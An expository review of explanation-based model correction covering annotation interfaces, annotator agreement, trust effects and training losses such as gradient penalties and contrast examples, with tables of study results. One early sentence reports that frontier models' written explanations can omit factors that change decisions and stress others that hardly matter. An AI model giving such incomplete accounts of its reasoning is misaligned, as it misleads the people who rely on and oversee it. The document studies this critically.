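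Larger models seem to be better at explaining their answers through counterfactual edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own answer. On film reviews, the smallest models of the two families succeeded 4% and 12% of the time, and the largest 89% and 87%. The larger models also made more of their edits on words that people had highlighted. Asking for a list of key words first usually increased that overlap but didn't reliably make the edits more successful, so the highlights looked more human but weren't reliably more faithful. Success at this task is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse the answer of almost any competent classifier without revealing whether the model also relied on "Spielberg".

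Written explanations from newer models have similar problems. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help predict behavior, but *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that they can omit factors that change decisions and stress others that hardly matter.

Corrections are even harder, because fine-tuning a model on corrected highlights teaches it to list different words when asked, which may not change how it classifies. Doi and colleagues found that classification performance hardly changed after this kind of training.

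### What decides the choice

For a linear classifier, the weights are exact, require no extra computation and are easy to edit, so there is little reason to use anything else. For a neural network whose weights are available, input times gradient is a reasonable default. It requires one backward pass, reflects every layer and can be used directly in a training penalty. Last-layer attention takes less computation but is a poor target for corrections, because training can easily change the displayed explanation without changing how the model makes its predictions.

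If corrections will be fed back to the model as edited training examples, the explanation method doesn't need to be differentiable, so LIME is a good option. The computation it needs is manageable for the ten posts in the newsgroup experiment but not for a hundred thousand. LIME also suits a model available only through an interface, provided the interface returns probabilities. If it returns only text, the model can be asked to highlight the words it relied on, and masking those words will show whether they matter. Extract-then-classify makes sense when people need to know exactly which words reached the classifier and can accept some loss of accuracy.

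The check after retraining should use a different method from the one that produced the display. If a user removed "Spielberg" from an attention display, the simplest check is to delete the name from some reviews and see whether the model's outputs still change.

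## Designing the correction task for annotators

Besides displaying the model's reasons, designers of a correction task must decide what annotators can click, whether to show them the right answer, and how much they need to mark. These choices affect how long a correction takes and which words annotators mark.

### Correcting highlights or marking from scratch

XMD, Lee and colleagues' debugging tool, shows each sentence in two panels. The upper panel shows the sentence with its correct label, and the lower panel shows it with the model's output and highlights. Clicking a word opens a menu with "add", "remove" and "reset". XMD marks added words with a plus sign and removed words with a cross, and "reset" undoes the choice. When the user finishes, XMD retrains the model, which the user can then download.

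Lee and colleagues timed two graduate students on 50 examples. Correcting the model's highlights took about 60 seconds per example, while marking important words from scratch took about 110. The students never saw the same example under both methods, so familiarity didn't affect the times, but with so few examples, some of the gap could come from easier sentences in the correction set. The researchers then used these times to simulate two annotators working in parallel, and corrections helped most when the annotators had less than an hour.

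Correcting existing highlights works only if the annotator reads the sentence. Annotators marking from scratch have to look for evidence, but those correcting highlights can glance at them, find them plausible and move on. An untouched highlight may therefore mean approval or inattention.

### Remove, add or adjust

Two buttons are easy to learn and easy to turn into training targets, but annotators can't use them to express everything they want to say. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 crowd workers teach a model to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced each output and could comment on it in their own words. They asked to change a feature's weight in 81 of their 258 comments, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". They asked to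 remove a feature, add one or reverse its direction in only 28. Ten comments were about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming and fishing. Nearly half contained no usable feedback, for example because they only expressed agreement.

Only one participant asked for a feature that was missing from the chart, although the person's full profile was also on the screen. People seem to correct what a chart shows, so annotators will probably use an "add" button much less than a "remove" button. Designers who want additions may have to ask for them directly.

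Annotators can also rank the features by importance, as Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) propose in *Active Learning++*. In their test, using the rankings to choose which examples to ask about brought the model to an F1 score of 0.54 after about 12 questions, compared with 26 without the rankings. But the "annotator" was a second model trained on all the training data, which could rank every feature consistently, while a person would get tired and might manage only the top three.

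### One example or the whole task

XMD also has a screen for the whole task that lists words by their average importance. Clicking a word shows every example that contains it, and removing the word applies to all of those examples, whatever their labels.

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback with simulated users. For single examples, they reused existing human highlights on film-review sentences. For the whole task, they used a fixed list of group names as the words to remove. The accuracy figures below therefore show what the training method can do with tidy feedback, which real users may not supply.

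The first table covers single-example feedback on sentiment. The model trained on film-review sentences, so the other three columns are for out-of-distribution data. One penalty uses squared error and the other uses absolute error.

| Training | Film-review sentences | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Squared error | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
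| Absolute error | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

Apart from a small loss on Amazon reviews, everything improved. The largest gain was 12.5 points, on full film reviews. (Lee and colleagues give the tool's best out-of-distribution improvement as 18%, which is more than their tables show, even in relative terms.)

The results for whole-task feedback on hate speech are much less encouraging. Lee and colleagues applied the removals to examples the model had classified correctly, examples it had classified incorrectly, or all of them. The model was trained on the dataset shown in the first column.

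| Removals applied to | Penalty | STF (training source) | HatEval | Gab Hate Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5% | 88.2% | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| Correct outputs | Squared | 89.2% | 90.1% | 62.3% | 67.9% |
| Correct outputs | Absolute | 89.1% | 90.1% | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| Wrong outputs | Squared | 88.9% | 86.3% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| Wrong outputs | Absolute | 89.3% | 88.8% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
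| All outputs | Squared | 90.0% | 88.4% | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| All outputs | Absolute | 89.7% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 70.2% |

Each of the six settings lost accuracy on at least one outside dataset. Only selected cells in the table support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that removing the group names improves performance both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Averaged over the three outside datasets, accuracy was 73.3% without feedback and between 71.4% and 74.8% with it. A developer who picked the setting with the best in-distribution score, 90.0%, would have gotten an outside average of 73.1%, slightly worse than using no feedback. The table gives no measure of spread, so some of these differences may be noise.

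One plausible reason is that a group's name can help identify the target of a hostile sentence, even though it isn't proof of hate. A model that ignores the name everywhere loses that information. The two tables don't show whether single-example feedback is better in general, because they also differ in the task and the source of the simulated feedback. But they are a good reason to look through the examples XMD shows before removing a word from all of them.

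### Showing or hiding the correct label

XMD shows users the correct label. Zaidan and colleagues also worked from known labels for their main dataset, for which one of them highlighted the text supporting the label in each of 1,800 film reviews.

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, hid the existing labels and asked crowd workers to choose their own and explain them. They argue that people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and that a supplied label may match some groups' intuitions better than others'. Annotators could also label a sentence neutral, although the original dataset labelled it positive or negative, so they didn't have to invent evidence for a sentiment they didn't see. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar interface for experts, who must give both a label and a written reason. The method uses language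 models' labels to select difficult cases but hides those labels from the experts to avoid bias.

If the task hides the label, some highlights will support the wrong one. When Zaidan and colleagues' annotators chose their own labels, they matched the reference labels 92% to 97% of the time, so up to 8% of reviews would come back with evidence for the wrong side. Such evidence can look normal. Two of these annotators used the same four passages to support opposite labels. One was a remark that the film *Beloved* "acts like an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story".

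Designers also choose the order of the questions. Brandl and Eberle had annotators mark the evidence for a climate claim before choosing its label. This may discourage people from picking a label quickly and then looking for words to support it.

It makes sense to show annotators the labels if the labels are reliable and the aim is to repair a model. If the labels are in doubt, hiding them gives the researcher an independent judgment of each label along with the highlights.

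### How much to mark

Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to highlight the most important words and phrases, as they noticed them, until there was enough for "convincing support". The researchers said this should produce several highlights per review and gave examples, such as "the romance was enchanting" for a positive label. Even with the same instructions and software, one of two paid students averaged 5 highlights per review and the other averaged 10.

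The table compares the students with two of the researchers, who had done an earlier pilot with less detailed guidelines.

| Annotator | Highlights per review | Also marked by student 1 | Also marked by researcher 2 | Also marked by anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 5.02 | – | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Researcher 1 | 6.52 | 49.0% | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| Student 2 | 10.14 | 42.3% | 67.8% | 80.9% |
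| Researcher 2 | 11.36 | 39.7% | – | 75.5% |

Researcher 2's highlights overlapped with 80% of student 1's, but student 1's overlapped with only 40% of researcher 2's. These percentages suggest that people largely agree on the strongest evidence but differ on when to stop highlighting. They overstate agreement, because any overlap between two highlights counted as a match and the pairwise comparisons excluded reviews that the two people labeled differently.

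If training counted every unmarked word as unimportant and used student 1's highlights as the target, the penalty would push the model away from about 60% of the passages that researcher 2 considered evidence. It would be safer to leave unmarked words without a target, or to pool several people's highlights first.

More precise wording doesn't obviously solve the problem. In two sentiment tasks, Jakobsen and colleagues asked annotators to mark all the words that showed evidence for their label. In a common-sense question task, hoping for short, precise rationales, they told annotators to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence. Annotators marked 30% and 32% of the words in the sentiment tasks and 33% in the common-sense task. The stricter wording didn't make the highlights shorter than in the other tasks, though it may still have had some effect, since the tasks differ.

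Telling annotators how long an excerpt should be may work better. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and paste in an excerpt as support. Without guidance on length, workers tended to send excerpts that were too short. When asked for two or three sentences, they usually sent an excerpt clear enough to show why they had chosen the label. McDonnell and colleagues also tried detailed instructions with examples for each level of relevance, but workers found these frustrating and kept running into cases the instructions didn't cover.

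### Whose reasons the model learns

Some of the disagreement is related to annotators' demographic groups. Jakobsen and colleagues collected labels and highlights from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). One person from each group annotated each example. Because people who choose different labels will highlight different words, the researchers compared highlights only where all six had chosen the same label. This left 209 of 480 examples in one sentiment dataset, 152 of 263 in the other and 161 of 500 common-sense questions.

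Even on these examples, the groups' highlights differed. Young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups on the sentiment tasks, while White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's. On a common-sense question about where people would be standing in a line outside, annotators agreed on the answer "bus depot". Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person might justify this answer by highlighting "people standing" and another by highlighting "a line outside".

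The researchers then compared the highlights with machine rationales from 16 models. On the sentiment tasks, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on film reviews. The overlap score averaged 0.29 out of 1, with a modest average gap of about 0.05 between the best- and worst-matched groups. Each example had only one annotator per group, and each annotator saw about ten examples, so some of that gap may reflect differences between individuals rather than groups. The researchers also excluded many people whose stated ethnicity didn't match their recruitment profile, especially Latino annotators who identified as White, so ethnic identity is more clear-cut in these groups than in the population.

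Training on human rationales teaches a model to match particular annotators' highlights, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal whose. Jakobsen and colleagues found that a model's agreement with a group's labels didn't predict its agreement with that group's highlights. Recruiting annotators from several groups and recording who marked what at least makes it possible to check whose highlights the model matches.

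### Anchoring on the model's answer

People who see the model's answer may shift their own answers towards it. Ghai and colleagues tested this by dividing 36 participants into three groups. One saw only the person's profile, one also saw the model's output, and one saw the output with a bar chart explaining it. Each participant taught an early model, which started at 50% to 55% accuracy, and a late one, which started at about 80%.

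| Participants saw | Agreed with early model | Agreed with late model |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 55.0% | 47.9% |
| Profile and output | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| Profile, output and explanation | 62.9% | 60.0% |

The late-stage model was more accurate overall, but annotators saw only the cases it was least sure of, so agreeing with it was often a mistake. Explanations improved the labels of participants who had done well on 20 practice questions and worsened the labels of those who had done badly, who became more likely to accept a wrong output. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help the people who knew least about incomes. The evidence is tentative because each group had twelve people, and anchoring to the model's outputs had no significant effect on the accuracy of the models participants trained.

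*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models also sway people's judgments of how plausible an answer is.

Participants in Ghai and colleagues' study anchored on a label. XMD's users already have the correct label, so their risk is accepting bad highlights, which the study didn't measure. This risk could well be larger, because people have no correct highlights to compare them with.

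In a second, more reassuring experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, reviewers saw another worker's relevance label and supporting excerpt, and had to say whether they agreed and write down why. They corrected 82% of the wrong labels and changed none of the correct ones. Having to justify agreement may have helped, since accepting a label took as much writing as rejecting it. A correction tool could occasionally ask users for a written reason when they leave every highlight unchanged. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) suggest having software propose excerpts to workers, but warn about the effect of poor proposals.

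### What correcting does to trust

Explanations can make trust more accurate. In Ghai and colleagues' study, participants who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 on average and in the late model at 2.99. Participants who saw only the outputs didn't adjust their trust in this way. The explanations also made the task less satisfying for people who said they didn't enjoy complex thinking.

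Making corrections might reduce trust, because it makes people dwell on errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In the first, 107 crowd workers reviewed a face detector that was right 80% of the time in every round. Some only said whether each output was correct, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes around faces. Those who redrew boxes were more likely to think the detector had got worse. According to the abstract, feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the difference in perceived accuracy was not quite statistically significant, and the difference in trust was not significant. An earlier study by the same researchers had found both effects.

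The other two experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 students, are closer to rationale correction. Participants reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers had deliberately reversed its evidence for three words, including "hardware", so that it had obvious faults to correct. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the outputs and rated the words, and some also rewrote the list of words. These differences in feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

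Honeycutt and colleagues think subjectivity is the explanation. A face is either in the box or not, so redrawing the box means correcting an error, whereas choosing the five best words is partly a matter of opinion. They may be right, but the experiments also differ in other ways, such as one using images and the other text, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly.

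In both text experiments, participants thought the program became more accurate from round to round, although its accuracy never changed. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the program was updating, and had them wait 45 seconds between rounds to make this believable. But participants who gave no feedback and weren't told about any updates had the same impression. A user's impression that a model is improving is therefore a poor reason to stop correcting it.

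### Whether asking for reasons improves the labels

Asking for a reason may make people think harder about the label. McDonnell and colleagues tested this on 700 web pages, with five crowd judgments per page for each version of the task, and compared the results with existing expert judgments. They ignored the excerpts people gave as reasons when measuring accuracy, so any improvement came from having to provide them.

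| Measure | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Together, three workers who supplied excerpts came close to 90% accuracy, better than five workers who supplied only labels. For people who had completed at least 20 tasks, a task took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. These people were only 8% of the workers but did about half of the judging. Newcomers took longer, and the time for the excerpt version fell more slowly with practice. The two-second difference is still surprising because highlighting roughly doubled the time for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, although they had to mark many phrases instead of one excerpt.

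Experienced workers might have been drawn to the excerpt version and raised its score. Kutlu and colleagues checked this on the 43% of the data that remained after some files were lost. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so experience doesn't explain the gain. Pay is harder to rule out, because both versions paid five cents and Kutlu and colleagues accept that this could have affected the results. Slower workers, for instance, may have given up on the excerpt version.

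Requiring a reason also makes careless work easier to spot. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a crowd task that asked for a label and a short written explanation. The researchers rejected 49.2% of the submissions, mainly because the explanations were meaningless or obviously copied. Many of those submissions would have looked honest with labels alone. The benefit is probably smaller with careful annotators, such as those in the study by Zaidan and colleagues, who were at least 92% accurate with or without highlighting.

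Filtering labels by the content of their reasons has had mixed results. McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgments whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's, and the accuracy of five workers' combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%. But in *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected about 25,000 further judgments and found that the same kind of filtering reduced accuracy.

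Some labels are also hard to support with an excerpt. A single passage can show that a page is relevant but not that it's irrelevant, because the relevant part may be elsewhere. Workers who chose "not relevant" often pasted in a summary of the page's actual subject, and some just wrote "N/A". Labels like "not hateful" and "neutral" have the same problem. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when workers judged a page relevant, but decided against it because "not relevant" would then have been the quickest answer.

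## Updating the model from corrected rationales

When someone strikes out a word in a model's rationale, a program has to use that correction to update the model's weights. Teso and colleagues group the methods for doing this by whether the correction enters as new training data, an extra loss, a hard constraint or a direct edit to the model's parameters.

### Two words that always occur together

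Suppose "dull" and "Tuesday" appear together in every negative review and in no positive one, perhaps because one harsh critic publishes on Tuesdays. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, and here a higher total means "negative". If fitting the labels requires a total of 2 on these reviews, the classifier can give each word a weight of 1, or give "dull" a weight of 2 and "Tuesday" a weight of 0.

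| Review contains | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 | 2 |
| Only "dull" | 1 | 2 |
| Only "Tuesday" | 1 | 0 |

The two models differ only on reviews that the training data don't contain, so they fit the labels equally well. But training usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. With strength b, the penalty is 2b for (1, 1) and 4b for (2, 0). Training therefore pushes the model toward (1, 1), which counts any mention of Tuesday as criticism.

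Now a person marks "Tuesday" as irrelevant, and the program adds a penalty of L times the square of that word's weight. The total penalty for (1, 1) rises to 2b + L, while the total for (2, 0) stays at 4b, so (2, 0) is better only when L exceeds 2b.

Training can also settle on intermediate weights. Among pairs of weights that add up to 2, the total penalty is lowest when "Tuesday" has a weight of 2b/(2b + L). This weight is 0.5 when L = 2b and falls to 0.1 only when L reaches 18b. A penalty of this kind reduces the model's use of a word but never eliminates it. Users of EluciDebug could eliminate it by setting the weight to zero by hand, but a review with both words then scores only 1 until retraining raises the weight of "dull".

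### Penalizing gradients

A neural network has no single weight for "Tuesday". Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized the gradient instead, which for the score of a linear model is just the word's weight. Their loss has three parts:

total loss = label loss + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (model weight)²

The first sum runs over every feature of every example. A is 1 where a person has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is of the model's log probabilities, summed over the possible labels. The last term is weight decay.

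The method needs a differentiable model and features that people can judge, which rules out marking individual numbers in a word vector. Ross and colleagues penalize bad evidence rather than reward good evidence because a model that is already confident should have small gradients even on valid features, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. The link between confidence and small gradients also limits the method, because a small gradient on "Tuesday" may only mean that the review is far from the boundary between the labels.

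One test joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that the species of iris and the type of tumor both predicted the label. A network trained on the combined data was 92% accurate, but only 81% accurate when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test set. When they trained the network with a penalty on its gradients for those measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

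A test similar to the two-word example used 5×5 color images and two rules that always agreed. In each image, either the four corners had the same color and the three top-middle pixels all had different colors, or neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. Penalizing it for relying on the corner pixels made it learn the other rule, but this took corrections on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some corrected images, 50 corrected images were enough.

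The effect of a correction also depends on which pixels the person marks as irrelevant. When everything except the corners was marked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when it had only labels. When only the corners were marked, accuracy on small training sets was lower than with no corrections. Ross and colleagues suspect that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four can match in only 4. If a correction rules out an easy cue, the model has to learn a harder one, and a few labels may not be enough.

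Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same spurious cue, a model that relies on the cue may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the explanation penalty are about the same size. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ₁ the label loss had little influence and the model did no better than guessing.

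The method also has a version for when nobody knows which features are wrong. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model, and repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model with the most sensible reasons. On the iris and tumor data, the later models did worse in training but better on test data without the iris features.

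### Which distance to penalize

Later methods often compare the machine rationale with a full human rationale, in which every word has a target of 1 or 0. Joshi and colleagues list six losses that measure the distance between the two. The table shows three of them, before and after retraining, for an example in which the person marks "dull" as important (1) and "Tuesday" as unimportant (0).

| Importance scores | Squared error | Absolute error | Order loss |
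|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull" 0.6, "Tuesday" 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| "Dull" 0.6, "Tuesday" 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0 |

Squared error pushes hardest on the scores that are furthest from their targets, while absolute error pushes equally on all of them. Both keep pushing until "dull" reaches 1 and "Tuesday" reaches 0. Order loss, which is a ranking loss, only requires every important word to score higher than every unimportant one:

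order loss = Σ [min(score of important word ÷ highest unimportant score − 1, 0)]²

The sum runs over the important words, and a word adds nothing once it scores higher than every unimportant word. Joshi and colleagues recommend this loss for noisy highlights because it doesn't force a wrongly marked word's score up to 1. In the example, though, the loss is zero while "Tuesday" still has a score of 0.5.

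The other three losses are less distinct than they look. Joshi and colleagues' Huber loss switches from squared to absolute error when the average error reaches 1. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a larger average error, so for them the loss is half the squared error. Their versions of cross-entropy and KL divergence count only the words the person marked as important, so they raise the score of "dull" and lower that of "Tuesday" only if the scores have to add up to a fixed total, as attention weights do. The targets then need to add up to the same total, so Ferreira and colleagues divide them by the number of highlighted words, which gives each word in a four-word highlight a target of 0.25.

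None of these losses helps reliably. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied a cross-entropy penalty to the last-layer attention of four small language models on 14 classification tasks. Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, but by their bootstrap test the gain was consistent in only 10, five of them with BERT. They ran each combination only three times, so these counts are rough. On hate speech, pooling every annotator's highlights mostly worked better than keeping only the words that all of them marked.

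As with the attention displays, the model can satisfy the penalty in its last layer while still using the same words. Attention rollout is harder to manipulate this way, but an ordinary penalty hardly changed it. The rationale and label losses seem to conflict. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a transformer only to match human highlights, agreement on rollout reached 89.4 out of 100. When they also trained it on the labels, raising λ lowered the rationale loss but raised the label loss.

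### Training on labels and reasons in turn

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, blame this kind of conflict on adding the two losses together. Each loss pushes the model's weights in some direction, and if the directions are opposed, the pushes partly cancel out and the model hardly learns. Their method for image classifiers keeps the two apart. It adds a *mapping layer* between the layers that detect visual features and the layers that choose the label, and then alternates between two stages:

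1. Update the whole network on the label loss, as in ordinary training.
2. Black out everything except the region a person highlighted, and compute the visual features of what is left. Then update only the mapping layer, so that the features it passes on from the full image become more like those of the highlighted region.

They tested it on very small training sets. Two of the tasks used simple drawings, one of foxes and cats with triangular or round heads and the other of triangles pointing up or down. The third used photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. The table gives average test accuracy over 30 models, with the penalty of Ross and colleagues for comparison.

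| Task | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat | 50 | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| Fox or cat | 100 | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| Fox or cat | 1,000 | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Triangle up or down | 10 | 59.5% | 57.6% | 73.2% |
| Triangle up or down | 100 | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Bird species | 30 | 62.7% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Bird species | 60 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |

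The two-stage models also agreed with each other much more often. When trained on 50 drawings of foxes and cats, two of them gave the same answer on 93% of test images, compared with 56% for two models trained only on labels.

These gains are large, but it is less clear that they come from separating the losses. Tao and Shokri also kept the mapping layer and trained on both losses at once. This was far worse than alternating between them with 30 bird photographs, at 54.5%, but made no difference with 50 foxes and cats and was slightly better with 50 triangles. The method also doesn't stop a model from using a spurious cue. When they added a small square to each training image in a position that revealed its label, training on 1,000 foxes and cats gave 72.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 60.1% from labels alone and 90.3% without the squares.

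Tao and Shokri argue that highlights are worth their price, but their results for foxes and cats support this only on a small budget. They put the price of highlights at 3.6 cents an image on top of 1.2 cents for the label, so a highlighted image costs as much as four labelled ones. With 100 highlighted images, accuracy was 79.9%, while the same money would buy 400 labels and an accuracy somewhere between 70.7% and 75.4%. On a larger budget, labels alone did better, reaching 88.1% with 1,500 images, while 500 highlighted images cost more and reached 87.4%.

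### Contrast examples with a margin

A correction can also enter through the training examples. Zaidan and colleagues used a *support vector machine*, a linear classifier that tries to put every training example on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. The model should be less sure of the label for the copy, because it has lost some of its evidence. For a positive review, the rule is:

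score of the full review − score of the copy ≥ μ

Here μ is the margin, the smallest drop in score that satisfies the rule. Breaking the rule is allowed but adds a penalty. A separate setting controls the size of the penalty, so a developer can lower it if the highlights are unreliable.

In the two-word example, a person highlights "dull", and the copy contains only "Tuesday". The difference between the two scores is the weight of "dull". With μ = 2, the weights (1, 1) break the rule and (2, 0) satisfy it. The rule doesn't constrain the weight of "Tuesday", which falls only because "dull" now reaches the required total alone and training penalizes large weights. The method is therefore safe to use with annotators who stop highlighting early, since it doesn't treat unmarked words as irrelevant. But if "Tuesday" helped to fit other labels in the training data, it would keep some of its weight.

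Standard software can do all this. The program subtracts the copy's feature vector from the original's, divides the difference by μ and adds the result as another training example. Here, the result is half the feature vector of a review containing only the word "dull", with the label "negative".

With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Zaidan and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on only the highlighted phrases, and it did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out. This may be partly because the test reviews were complete, so the first classifier had to score a lot of text unlike its training data.

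The method needs a way to remove evidence without adding any. Deleting a phrase works for a classifier that only checks which words are present, but a program that parses sentences may misparse what remains, so Zaidan and colleagues suggest replacing each deleted word with a dummy word. Removing evidence from images is harder. The crossing in the middle distinguishes an 8 from a 0, and painting over it in white or black creates new shapes that can affect the classifier's output.

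### CAIPI: turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI works with any classifier and uses LIME to explain the classifier's predictions. It selects unlabelled examples that the model is unsure about and asks the user to check each prediction and its explanation. When the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the example that shouldn't have counted. For each marked part, CAIPI makes c copies of the example with the same label and a different value for that part. It then adds the example and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

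If a user marks three words and c is 5, the program adds 15 copies. The replacement value can be random, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training example with the same label. That last option would leave "Tuesday" in place, because all the other negative reviews contain it too.

Deleting "Tuesday" from the two-word review leaves a negative review containing only "dull". If the original and the copy both have to score exactly 2, the weight of "Tuesday" must be 0. Teso and Kersting make the same argument for support vector machines in general. When two copies lie exactly on the margin, they have equal scores, so whatever differs between them has no effect on the score. Copies further from the boundary don't need to have equal scores, and they may not influence the model at all.

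Their first experiment used clothing photographs in ten categories. Each had a small patch in one corner whose shade indicated the category in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained on labels alone was 48% accurate. CAIPI, which adds copies of the training images with the patch randomized, raised accuracy to 82% with one copy per image. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85%, which CAIPI exceeded with more copies per image. The comparison between update methods is fair, but it assumes that someone corrects every training image, which few people would be willing to do.

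They also reused the 5×5 color images, this time letting the program choose its examples, and corrected the model towards one of the two rules. The corrections had little effect on an ordinary support vector machine. When the support vector machine penalized the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, it moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections favored. The two-word example suggests why. With squared weights, (1, 1) has a penalty of 2 and (2, 0) a penalty of 4, so a correction has to overcome that difference. With absolute weights, both penalties are 2, so even a slight correction is enough to decide between them.

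In the last of these experiments, the model learned to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Teso and Kersting used a statistical test to select about a fifth of the words as relevant, and corrected the model whenever LIME highlighted any others. The corrected model's explanations stayed closer to the relevant words throughout than those of a model without corrections.

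In all three experiments, a program supplied corrections that were always right and complete. For real users, Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight in training. They also ran LIME ten times for each explanation and kept the parts that came up most often, because LIME's results can vary between runs, and a user who saw only one run might correct something the model doesn't depend on.

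The study's only participants were 17 students, who made no corrections. They watched a program learn to classify tiny images. Its outputs were the same each time, but its explanations differed. Six students believed the program had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations, compared with 11 when the explanations became correct and 2 when they stayed wrong. This supports showing explanations to users, but it is not evidence of how well people correct them.

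### Raising a word's prior in naive Bayes

DUALIST, the interactive system that Settles built, lets users attach a label directly to a word. Its classifier is *naive Bayes*, which estimates how often each word appears under each label and multiplies these probabilities together for all the words in a text:

P(word | label) = (prior + times the word appears under that label) ÷ total for that label

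The prior is a count of imaginary appearances, normally 1, that keeps a rare word from getting a probability of zero. When a user labels a word, DUALIST adds 50 imaginary appearances to the word's prior for that label.

Suppose "dull" and "Tuesday" each appear 20 times in negative reviews and never in positive ones, and the totals for the two labels are about equal. Each word then favors "negative" by 21 to 1. If the user labels "dull" as negative, its ratio rises to 71 to 1, but the ratio for "Tuesday" hardly changes, and the model still classifies a review that contains only "Tuesday" as negative. So raising a prior strengthens good evidence without removing bad evidence. DUALIST does allow a word to have several labels, and labelling "Tuesday" as both positive and negative would bring its ratio down to 71 to 51, close to neutral.

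DUALIST is fast and also uses unlabelled text. It first builds a rough classifier from the labelled words alone and runs it on the unlabelled documents. It then recounts the words, giving each of those documents a tenth of the weight of a labelled one. Settles tested this with ten labelled words per topic and no labelled documents. On messages from 20 newsgroups, the extra step raised accuracy from 50.1% to 70.7%, and training took about seven seconds. A program picked the ten words for each topic using the labels of the whole collection, so words chosen by a person might not have worked as well.

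Every labelled word gets the same boost, however weak it is as evidence. On three of the four collections where Settles compared them, labelling 90 more words helped much more than labelling 100 documents. On the fourth, Reuters news stories, the extra words made the results worse. The program choosing the words had to supply 100, when people would probably have stopped sooner, and it ended up with choices like "south" for company acquisitions and "proven" for gold.

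### Making the highlight part of the output

Some models learn to produce the highlight as well as the label. A *joint* model has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the label and one that marks each word as evidence or not. Its loss is the label loss plus a weighted loss for the marks, so a corrected rationale becomes a second thing to get right. Zaidan and colleagues proposed an early form of this in 2007, in which training maximizes

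P(label | text) × P(highlight | text, label, model weights)

The second factor estimates what an annotator would highlight if the model's weights were correct. It has to account for annotators who lose patience or prefer certain kinds of evidence. But it doesn't need contrast examples, so it could also handle the crossing in the 8.

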